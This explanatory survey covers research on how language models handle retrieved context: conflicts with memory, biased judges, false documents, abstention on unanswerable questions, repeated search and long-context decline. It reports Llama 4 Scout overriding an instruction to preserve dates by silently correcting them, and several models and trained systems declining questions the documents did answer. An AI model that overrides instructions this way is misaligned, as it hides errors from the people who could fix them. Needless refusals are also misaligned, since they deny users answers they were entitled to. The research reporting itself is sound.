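Conflicts between context and memory can also arise in routine work, such as turning database records into sentences. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) tested this with nine open-weight models. The models received short records that each listed a subject, a relation and a value, and had to express every fact in a sentence or two without adding anything.

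The facts concerned Czech and Slovak subjects, about which models have learned less than about world-famous ones. The 2,847 inputs each contained one to nine facts. Of these, 1,023 were true, 912 were counterfactual (the team had swapped in other real names, places or dates) and 912 were fictional, with invented names. Each model wrote up every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, graded the faithfulness of each output from 1 to 5.

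On the 912 inputs that existed in all three versions, the average score was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. Counterfactual inputs scored 0.049 points lower than true ones. A single small mistake lowers an output's score by one point, so the gap equals about one extra small mistake in every 20 outputs. Language made far more difference, with the small models averaging 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian.

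The penalty may be small partly because the models often didn't recognise the false facts. If a model hasn't learned a fact, the context can't conflict with what it learned. When asked to label each input as true, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the small models scored between 33% and 36%, about what guessing would give. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two largest models averaged 4.92 even on inputs they had labelled counterfactual, against 4.94 on those they had labelled true.

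There were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout had been told to preserve every date exactly, but when a record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, it wrote 1620, the real year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not been born yet. A stronger instruction, to treat every record as authoritative even if it seemed false, did not raise the average score. Correcting a false date is welcome in most applications, but it is a serious fault in a program meant to report what a database contains, because it hides the error from anyone who could fix it.

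### How a weaker judge enlarged the effect

When Kochelka and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro grade the same outputs, the counterfactual penalty was 0.177 points, more than three times as large. If they had used only DeepSeek, they could have reported a clear conflict between context and memory.

Comparison with human grades showed that Kimi K3 was a more trustworthy judge than DeepSeek. The team first graded 540 outputs by hand and used those grades to improve the grading instructions, working with DeepSeek. DeepSeek seemed acceptable on this sample, with 81% of its scores within one point of the human score. The team then graded 108 new outputs. Kimi K3 gave exactly the same score as the human on 71% of them, and DeepSeek did so on 48%.

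The judges differed most over what counted as invented information. DeepSeek flagged hallucinations in 3.2% of the two largest models' outputs when the model had labelled the input true, and in 10.7% when the model had labelled it counterfactual. Kimi K3 flagged them in 0.6% and 0.7%, respectively.

Even the small penalty may come from bias in the judge, Kimi K3. It scored outputs higher than the human graders did, by 0.35 points on true inputs but only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the measured penalty. The hand-graded outputs included a larger share of difficult cases than the full set, so one can't simply subtract the bias, but the real penalty could well be zero.

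A judge model's own parametric knowledge can interfere with its grading. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a passage that recommends sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. A model repeated the advice accurately, as its task required, but the judge, GPT-4o, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A judge like this penalises faithful answers only when the context is false, so its errors look just like failures of the model under test. Researchers therefore need to check a judge against human grades separately for true and false contexts, because a single figure for overall agreement can hide the problem.

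### Why other studies found stronger conflicts

Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found that language models often reproduced the usual version of a process instead of the one they were given. The researchers asked ten language models to draw up formal models of business processes, such as handling a sales order, from either written descriptions or event logs. Some inputs shuffled the steps, and others reversed them, so that the process began with confirming the order and ended with the customer's first enquiry.

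Reversing and shuffling four processes gave eight altered descriptions and eight altered logs, so the ten models together made 80 attempts from each type of input. In 27 attempts from descriptions and 20 from logs, the result was closer to the standard process than to the one in the input. Telling the models to ignore background knowledge reduced these numbers to 13 and 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average similarity score on standard descriptions, 0.80 out of 1, but scored 0.33 on reversed ones and 0.11 on shuffled ones.

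A biased judge can't explain these results, because a program measured the similarity. It also can't explain the main results of Sun and colleagues, who used multiple-choice questions for most of their tasks.

Model size doesn't explain the difference well either. Kourani and colleagues found no direct link between size and faithfulness to unusual inputs. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with prompts that stated a false fact and then asked about it. Larger models tended to rely more on memory (a rank correlation of 0.53), though model families varied widely. Part of this trend arises because small models know less. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the book authors in the test, so they had no memorized answer to conflict with the prompt. In the Charles University study, however, the largest models were the most faithful.

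The task is a better explanation. Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed what the model had to do with them. When it only had to copy a sentence from the passage, a conflict with what it had learned made little difference. When it had to answer a question using only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted what it had learned than if the two agreed. Turning a record into a sentence is close to copying, whereas drawing up a process means working out the order of as many as 24 activities, which gives the model more chances to fall back on the usual order.

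The model's familiarity with the subject probably matters as well. Standard sales procedures appear in many more documents than the details of Czech local history do. The two studies differ in both task and familiarity, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes.

Small changes to a prompt can also greatly change how often a model answers from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and found that rewording the question changed this rate by as much as 95 percentage points for Qwen3-14B. The results of a study that uses one wording may therefore depend more on that wording than on the model.

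### What a false document does to an answer

A model that follows its context closely will also repeat the context's errors. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how often five models gave a false answer when shown a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows the results for three situations: the sentence only came before the question, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, and the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The last test used 100 questions and the others about 450.

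| Model | False sentence before the question | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The figures remain high even on questions the model can answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 279 of the 450 questions correctly without help. When a prompt quoted its own correct answer and then added the false sentence, it switched to the false answer on 98% of those questions. It switched somewhat less often when it had actually given the correct answer earlier in a conversation, mainly on well-known subjects. In that case, it accepted the false answer for 71% of the most popular subjects and 95% of the least popular.

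The instruction to rely on memory worked very well for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but it would also make them ignore corrections. Fouilhé and colleagues mention the men's football World Cup, where Argentina was the reigning champion until Spain won the 2026 final. A document naming Spain as champion contradicts the memory of a model trained before the final, just as a false document would, but the model has to follow the correct document to answer correctly.

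The instruction may also be less effective against longer or more convincing text. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from its own knowledge. It scored 89% when the accompanying passage agreed with its memory, 72% when the passage contradicted its memory implausibly, and 34% when the contradiction was plausible. Fouilhé and colleagues found that all 31 models they tested were more likely to give the false answer when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced a bare false statement. Real documents are often fluent and plausible even when wrong. But researchers wrote or altered most of the false text in these experiments, and Jeripity Venkata warns that such results do not reliably carry over to real retrieval systems.

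These figures suggest a rough test of when documents help. GPT-5.5 answered 62% of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly from memory. If it always gave the document's answer, its accuracy would equal the share of documents that were right, so adding documents would help only if more than 62% of them were right. The threshold is considerably higher on subjects that a model knows well.

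## What happens when the supplied text is relevant but does not contain the answer?

Models often answer a question even when the relevant text they receive does not contain the answer. In tests on models from 2024, retrieved documents led to more correct answers, but the models also abstained less often, and some of the extra answers were wrong. In a 2026 test, a single search made most models better at saying that they had no answer, but on average they still failed to say so for more than 40% of the unanswerable questions.

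Models are often given relevant text that lacks the answer, because search tools rarely report failure. As Chen, Hua and Xiao point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a search by meaning always returns the closest passages it can find, even if the collection contains no answer.

### Relevant, sufficient and true

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if and only if some answer would be plausible given the information in the context. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a context that states only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because he could live in Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. Under this definition, a reader may combine facts in up to four steps but may not invent links between them.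 For example, a context that gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't establish where Bob was born.

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the paper's authors, give an example in their summary, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. The question asks which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is relevant but doesn't help answer the question, while a passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient.

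Entailment, an older test, checks whether the context supports a particular answer that the tester already has. Any context that passes is sufficient, but the test can also reject sufficient context, because the tester's answer may be wrong or concern a different person with the same name. Checking sufficiency requires no reference answer, so a program can do it while a user is waiting.

The definition of sufficient context requires an answer to be plausible but not necessarily true. A document that gives the wrong birth year for a person is still sufficient context for a question about when that person was born, so a sufficiency check does not protect against the false documents discussed in the previous section.

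### How well can a model detect a gap?

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by hand, then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to label them too. They prompted it to break each question into smaller ones, answer those step by step, and then give a verdict. It agreed with the human label in 93% of cases when the prompt included one worked example, and in 87% without the example. A simple search for the reference answer in the context agreed in 81%, even though the search was given the answer. With only 115 cases, the true figure for the best prompt could be from about 87% to 96%.

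Chen and colleagues later ran the same prompt on GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, using harder material. They built pairs of contexts, one sufficient to answer the question and the other narrowly insufficient. One question was when the director of *Parasite* was born. The sufficient context has a passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another giving his birth year. The insufficient context replaces the birth-year passage with one about an award the film won in 2019, so it still contains a year, but not the right one.

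GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784 on these pairs, where guessing would score 0.5. The score is the share of pairs in which the model rated the sufficient side higher, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no verdicts, this equals the average of the model's accuracy on sufficient and insufficient cases, so it was right about 78% of the time. The 93% figure came from different cases, so the lower score doesn't mean that GPT-6 Luna is worse than a model from 2024.

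The choice of cases with insufficient text can matter more than the choice of classifier. On one well-known question set, Chen and colleagues counted how many of the question's words appeared in the passage. This separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The score fell to 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

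### What retrieval did to abstention in 2024

Joren and colleagues ran their classifier on three question sets. It labeled the context sufficient for 77% of FreshQA questions, where people had chosen the supporting web pages, but for only about 45% of Musique questions and 44% of HotpotQA questions. Raising the context limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference.

The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly, according to a grading model.

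| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | Musique, sufficient | Musique, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% | 41% | 83% | 50% | 68% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 44% | 83% | 61% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 33% | 74% | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28% | 7% | 23% | 10% | 64% | 38% |

Retrieval raised overall accuracy, but the models abstained less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident.

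These figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for exact rates. The paper doesn't name the question set they come from. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, but Claude's 52% doesn't match the table, which implies that Claude answered about 64% of FreshQA questions correctly with documents.

A fall in abstention can be appropriate. Without documents, a model is often right to abstain on FreshQA's changing facts, but once it has sufficient documents for 77% of the questions, it should answer most of them. The harm comes from answers that neither the context nor the model's own knowledge can support. This harm is clearer in the 115 hand-labelled cases. In the 52 with insufficient context, the five models tested abstained 50% to 73% of the time and hallucinated 15% to 40% of the time. With sufficient context, they still hallucinated between 3% (Claude) and 25%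 (Gemma) of the time, so better search alone would not have eliminated the problem.

In a more dramatic comparison by Rashtchian and Juan, Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Other papers have repeated this comparison, but it overstates the effect. The 10.2% covers all the questions, while the 66.1% covers only those for which the search didn't find enough information, and these may well be harder.

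### Correct answers from insufficient text

According to Joren and colleagues, the larger models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. They think the main reason is that the models already knew many of the answers from training. But some correct answers remained after the team removed the questions that a model could answer without documents, and the team found several other explanations:

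- The question has few possible answers. A model that guesses whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year has an even chance of being right.
- The context supplies one part of the answer and the model supplies the rest. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context mentions the game and, separately, that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.
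- The question is ambiguous and the model happens to choose the intended meaning.
- The classifier or the grading model made a mistake.

On the hand-labelled cases, the same three models answered only 10% to 23% correctly with insufficient context. The rate depends on how easy the questions are to guess or recall, and these cases came from a different mix of questions, so the 35% to 62% range is not a general rate.

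One remedy is to refuse whenever the context is insufficient, but that would also lose these correct answers. Based on the table and the share of sufficient contexts, it would have reduced GPT-4o's correct answers on Musique from about 71 per hundred questions to 37.

### Are the extra answers worth the extra errors?

Joren and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Musique with and without the supplied passages, and the results show both sides of the trade-off.

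| Llama 3.1 8B on Musique | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.8% | 19.6% |
| Abstained | 76.4% | 53.6% |
| Hallucinated | 20.8% | 26.8% |
| Questions answered (correct or hallucinated) | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| Hallucinations per question answered | 88% | 58% |

For every hundred questions, correct answers rose by 16.8 and hallucinations by 6. Hallucinations therefore rose as a share of all questions but fell as a share of answered questions, as in the invented example in the first section.

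Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, the passages add 16.8 − 6*k* points per hundred questions, so they help if *k* is below 2.8. The right penalty is probably lower than that for trivia but far higher for drug doses, where the passages would have made the model worse by this measure. Nobody should use a model for drug doses anyway if 58% of its answers are wrong.

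The trade-off doesn't always arise. On HotpotQA, giving the same model documents raised its correct answers from 18.8% to 36.8% and lowered its hallucinations from 24.2% to 22.8%.

### What newer models do

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an October 2026 test based on a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*. The models could search only the pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Those pages contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 questions had answers concerning things the wiki added later, such as copper horse armour. The test covered 27 models, some run both with and without extended reasoning, for 40 set-ups in all.

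To count as correct, an abstention had to acknowledge that the information was missing. A reply claiming that copper horse armour doesn't exist counted as a failure, because the model could not have known that.

| | No search | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions, average | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions, average | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
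| Correct abstention, GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| Correct abstention, Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| Correct abstention, Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% |

One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 set-ups. The two studies measured different things, so this does not necessarily contradict the 2024 result. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on all questions, including those that the documents had made answerable, while Thakur and colleagues counted them only on questions that should not have been answerable from either the wiki or the models' training.

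The retrieved pages also seem to make it easier for models to detect that the answer is missing. Given pages that listed leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, Gemma 4 31B pointed out that copper was not among them. Without pages, Llama 3.3 70B invented a figure of 8 armour points. False denials that the item or feature existed fell from 32% of replies without search to 14% after one search.

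Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with how often it correctly declined to answer.

Search is less useful when the problem lies in the question. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on questions about the future, questions with false premises (how many eggs do tigers lay?) and questions with missing details (what is the capital of Georgia?). Letting the models search raised accuracy on comparable answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average.

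Both groups still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable questions. A search for the capital of Georgia will find many pages about Tbilisi, but none will mention that the user might have meant the American state.

### Telling the model to use only the documents

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer only from the supplied text and to point out any gaps. Mohammadi (2026) wrote 30 cases for *When the Knowledge Runs Out* in which a user asks three questions at once and the reference material covers some or all of them. A student might ask whether a foreign degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. Without any instruction on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. With the instruction, these rates fell to 0% and 6%.

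The remaining errors were harder to see. For example, one answer gave 6.5 as the required score, although the supplied text said this only of "most programmes". Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker judge, found unsupported additions of this kind in 2% of its own answers to covered parts. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stronger judge, found them in 17%. One person wrote the cases and checked the judges in this small pilot, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the drop.

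Other tests suggest that the instruction works best when the gap is obvious. Chen and colleagues told 12 small and medium-sized open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the insufficient cases, which included near misses like the *Parasite* example. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested a harder case, replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Mohammadi reports that in that study, an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. This is not surprising, because the misleading passage counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition.

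A strict instruction to answer only from the context also prevents a model from using facts learned in training. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model this instruction and three true but irrelevant passages with each question. The model abstained all 147 times. Without any context, and with a different instruction, it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. Even with ordinary retrieval, it was about six percentage points less accurate than without context. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's team without context, but replied that it lacked the information when the search didn't find the team.

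Models can also abstain when the supplied text contains the answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 26% of the benchmark's answerable questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 21%. A test with only unanswerable questions would give higher scores to models that abstain too readily.

### Answering only above a threshold

Joren and colleagues proposed a more selective method that leaves the answering model unchanged. It combines two signals. One is a verdict on whether the context is sufficient, from a model called FLAMe, which is smaller and cheaper than Gemini. The other is the answering model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, then estimates the probability *p* that the answer is a hallucination:

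log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*P*

Here *S* is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, and *P* is the model's confidence. The weights *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ come from questions with known answers. The system answers only if *p* is below a threshold that the developer chooses.

This method allows a confident answer that the model may know from training, which a flat rule against answering from insufficient context would block. A hospital could set a strict limit and accept many refusals, while a trivia app could set a loose one.

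Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Adding the sufficiency verdict raised selective accuracy over confidence alone by more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest settings, and by more than 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of the questions. It did not improve selective accuracy for Gemma on Musique, where the model got only 18% right overall and its confidence was already low on most of its errors.

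Estimating confidence can take a lot of computation. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and then asked the model to judge whether they were correct. For commercial models, they used a single prompt that asked for the two most likely answers and their probabilities. FLAMe has 24 billion parameters, three times as many as the Llama model in the previous example.

Chen and colleagues show that the sufficiency check can take much less computation. Their tool, RINSE, adds up three scores: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage seems to contain an answer, and whether a small language model's internal numbers resemble those it produces for sufficient evidence. It takes about 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor and scored 0.837 on the paired test, against 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna. It had a modest effect as a filter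 in front of the 12 open models. The share of cases they answered fell from 64% to 51% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86% to 78% when it was sufficient.

### Training on "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues tested whether training could make two small models abstain more often, using 2,000 training examples from each question set. In one version, every example kept its reference answer. In the others, they changed the answer to "I don't know" in 20% of the examples, chosen either at random or from those with insufficient context. The table shows the results on Musique, with passages supplied in every case.

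| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: abstained | Llama: hallucinated | Mistral: correct | Mistral: abstained | Mistral: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Reference answers only | 29.2% | 31.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" in 20%, at random | 26.8% | 37.2% | 36.0% | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" in 20%, insufficient context | 25.0% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

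Both models hallucinated more after every kind of training than before. The "I don't know" examples made them abstain more than training on reference answers alone did, but not enough to bring hallucination back down to its original level.

The design probably contributed to this. About 56% of the available HotpotQA examples had insufficient context, or roughly 1,120 out of 2,000. Changing 400 of them left about 720 that trained the model to answer without enough evidence. The researchers also saved each model at two points in training and kept the version with the most correct answers, which favours models that attempt more questions.

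Later training methods make models abstain far more often, but the models also decline many questions that the documents do answer. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, which was trained to decline when the documents don't contain the answer. It abstained on 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for its base model, but attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Two similar models showed the same pattern, and none of the three clearly improved on ordinary models' trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones.

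Better training data might help. *GRACE* (2026) uses equal numbers of examples with sufficient and insufficient evidence, and warns that if the two kinds are too easy to tell apart, a model learns superficial patterns instead of learning to judge the evidence. Chen and colleagues make the more basic objection that rewarding correct answers also rewards a model for recalling facts that the documents don't contain. The model then learns the limits of its own memory rather than the limits of the evidence.

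### Searching again

When the missing fact is somewhere in the collection, the best response to a gap is to look for it. Google released a system built on this idea in June 2026. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a doctor who asks about a patient's discharge medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The system works as follows:

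1. A planning component decides which records to search, in this case pharmacy, nutrition and clinical notes.
2. Another component splits the request into simple queries and runs them.
3. The system drafts an answer from the passages it finds.
4. A model compares the request, the draft and the passages, and lists what is missing. Here it finds the medicines and the diet but nothing about allergies, so it suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events".
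5. The system searches again and repeats the check. Once the evidence is sufficient, it writes the final answer.

Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than standard retrieval on factual question sets. On FramesQA, a set of 824 questions that often need several documents, the system answered 90.1% correctly even when it first had to choose among four collections. Each extra round adds searches and model calls, but Rashtchian and Juan don't compare the system's speed with that of a single search. On speed, they report only a difference of less than 3% between two versions of the new system. They also give no results for questions that the records can't answer. Such questions matter because many patients have no allergic reaction to find, and the system has to be able to stop looking for one.

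*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a much smaller system can gain from the same approach. If the question is in which country the director of *Home Alone* was born, a first search may find the name Chris Columbus but not his birthplace. A model with 3 billion parameters then names the missing item, and the program adds it to the next query. Only the relevant sentences from each search go into the context, which keeps it short. With the same answering model, Llama-3-8B, and the same search method, exact matches on HotpotQA rose from 25% with a single search to 42% with up to four. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that need several facts, exact matches fell from 26% with no documents to 11% with a single search, but reached 39% with up to four.

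If the evidence is still incomplete after four rounds, this system answers anyway. The results count only exact matches, so they don't show whether repeated search reduces hallucination.

Repeated search tends to reduce abstention where researchers have measured it. In the *Minecraft* test, letting models request up to two more rounds of search lowered correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. GPT-OSS 120B, for instance, correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further searches it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they raised the limit on o4-mini's searches from 0 to 19. Accuracy stopped improving at around seven searches, but abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling and the cost per correct response kept rising.

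The value of searching again therefore depends on how often the collection holds the answer. Suppose a correct answer and a correct abstention are worth the same, and a share *u* of the questions is unanswerable. On the averages from the *Minecraft* test, the extra rounds of searching change the number of correct responses per hundred questions by 0.8(1 − *u*) − 10.0*u*. The change is positive only if *u* is below about 7%. The threshold should be higher for questions like those in FramesQA or HotpotQA, which often need a second search. In the *Minecraft* test, the first search found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so later searches could add little.

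The type of search may also matter. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three sets and compared two systems that could search repeatedly. One combined search by meaning with keyword search, while the other required exact words to appear. The exact-word system abstained on 83% of the questions and hallucinated on 8%, while the other abstained on 77% and hallucinated on 13%. The paper's explanation is that an exact-word search can return nothing, which is a clear sign that the evidence may not exist, whereas a search by meaning keeps returning passages that look relevant.

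## Does adding more context keep helping?

Adding more context keeps helping only while the extra text brings evidence the model lacked. After that, a longer prompt can make answers worse. The model may have more trouble finding the evidence, text that resembles the evidence may mislead it, and length itself may lower performance even when the model can find everything it needs. In recent tests, such misleading text lowers performance a lot. The position of the evidence matters much less than it did in 2023, and researchers still disagree about the effect of length itself.

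The overall decline in performance as inputs grow is popularly called "context rot", after the title of a 2025 study by Hong, Troynikov and Huber. They tested 18 models on inputs of up to 500,000 tokens, and none retrieved facts reliably across its whole context window. The extra text may also help little, as Joren and colleagues found when they raised their limit on retrieved text.

### Evidence in the middle of a prompt

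In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models often missed a fact in the middle of a long prompt but used the same fact when it was near the beginning or the end, an effect they called "lost in the middle." *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the result as a U-shaped curve of accuracy against position, and adds that large models reading natural text usually do best with the most recent part.

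The position of the relevant document now has only a small effect in large models, at least in prompts of moderate length. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 set-up with newer models. They gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through five positions from first to last. They asked 500 questions per language and scored the answers by exact match. The table shows the gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for four of the eight models, with extended reasoning switched off.

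| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500. The best score minus the worst can never be negative, so chance alone would produce some gap even if position had no effect. Position may therefore have had almost no effect on the English results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Li and colleagues also found that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering, though the extra reasoning makes them more expensive to run.

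Models can still do worse on a problem in the middle of a long prompt, depending on the text around it. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on problems surrounded by other text. When the surrounding text consisted of questions with their solutions, three of the four models scored within 6 points of their end-of-prompt results when the problem was in the middle of a 64,000-token prompt. When it consisted of questions alone, all four did worse in the middle. One possible reason is that unanswered questions compete with the one the model is supposed to answer.

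Position may matter even less in a working retrieval system. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research in which the effect of position became marginal because distractors at the ends of the prompt were affected too. Text in a favoured position has more influence, which helps if it is the right passage and hurts if it is a distractor.

### Similar documents from the wrong year

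Many collections contain nearly identical records, such as a company's accounts for successive years. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the company Seekr tested two models, each under three conditions, on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
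| The correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% | Reading |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% | Reading, or using the wrong year |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned | 37.1% of answered questions | 30.4% of answered questions | Reading, using the wrong year, or searching |

With only the correct statement, the model had nothing to search and no other year to confuse it with, so Llama's 4 wrong answers and Qwen's 6 were errors of reading or reasoning. Adding the other years' statements raised these numbers to 12 and 10. The correct statement was still in the prompt, so search can't explain the increase. When the system had to find the statement itself, accuracy fell by another 48 points for Llama and 57 for Qwen. Seekr attributes most of this drop to retrieving the wrong record.

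Accuracy in the last condition is the share of answered questions that were correct, while the other conditions use all 80 questions. Including the unanswered questions can't raise that accuracy, so the drop would be at least this large if all conditions were measured the same way. The model may have been right to leave some questions unanswered when the search had returned the wrong year.

The evidence on reading errors is weaker. Qwen's decline between the first two conditions is only four questions, which could easily be chance, though Llama's decline of eight is harder to attribute to chance. The extra statements also made the prompt longer, and Seekr reports no condition with unrelated statements of the same length, so length may have contributed to the decline. Seekr's best evidence that the models confused years comes from tracing which document shaped each answer. Some answers relied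 on a different, plausible statement even though the right one was available.

Measuring only accuracy can miss this kind of error. As Mansouri, Saad and colleagues point out in *FinRank*, company filings repeat similar facts across sections and years, so a model can give the correct number while relying on the wrong document. The same mistake might produce a wrong number next time.

Both of Seekr's models date from 2024. Newer models may confuse years less often, but they still make many mistakes on similar material. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find a single figure in an archive of scanned Treasury records. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%. Most of their failures were wrong numbers, often off by a single digit. These scores aren't comparable with Seekr's because the agents had to read scanned pages.

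### How a rival statement takes attention away

Attention may explain why similar text is more harmful than unrelated text. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on other tokens in the prompt leaves less for the evidence.

A single statement similar to the evidence can do more harm than thousands of unrelated words. Suppose the evidence contributes 1,000 to the sum in the attention formula and each of 1,000 unrelated tokens contributes 0.1. The evidence then gets 1,000/1,100, or 91%, of the attention. Adding one near-copy of the evidence that also contributes 1,000 would cut this to 48%.

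Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effect of longer context on five small models. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time when the added text was random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence, at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. When the added text was statements in the same format as the code sentence, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens and above.

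Nearly all of that damage came from statements that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time when no statement contradicted the evidence and 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did. Statements about the codes of other things had very little effect.

Nothing in the contradictory prompts marks either code as correct, so no model could reliably pick the one the researcher had in mind. But in the Treasury questions, the year shows which statement to use. The low accuracy in Liu's test is therefore better evidence that contradictions in a prompt are harmful than that models confuse documents they could tell apart.

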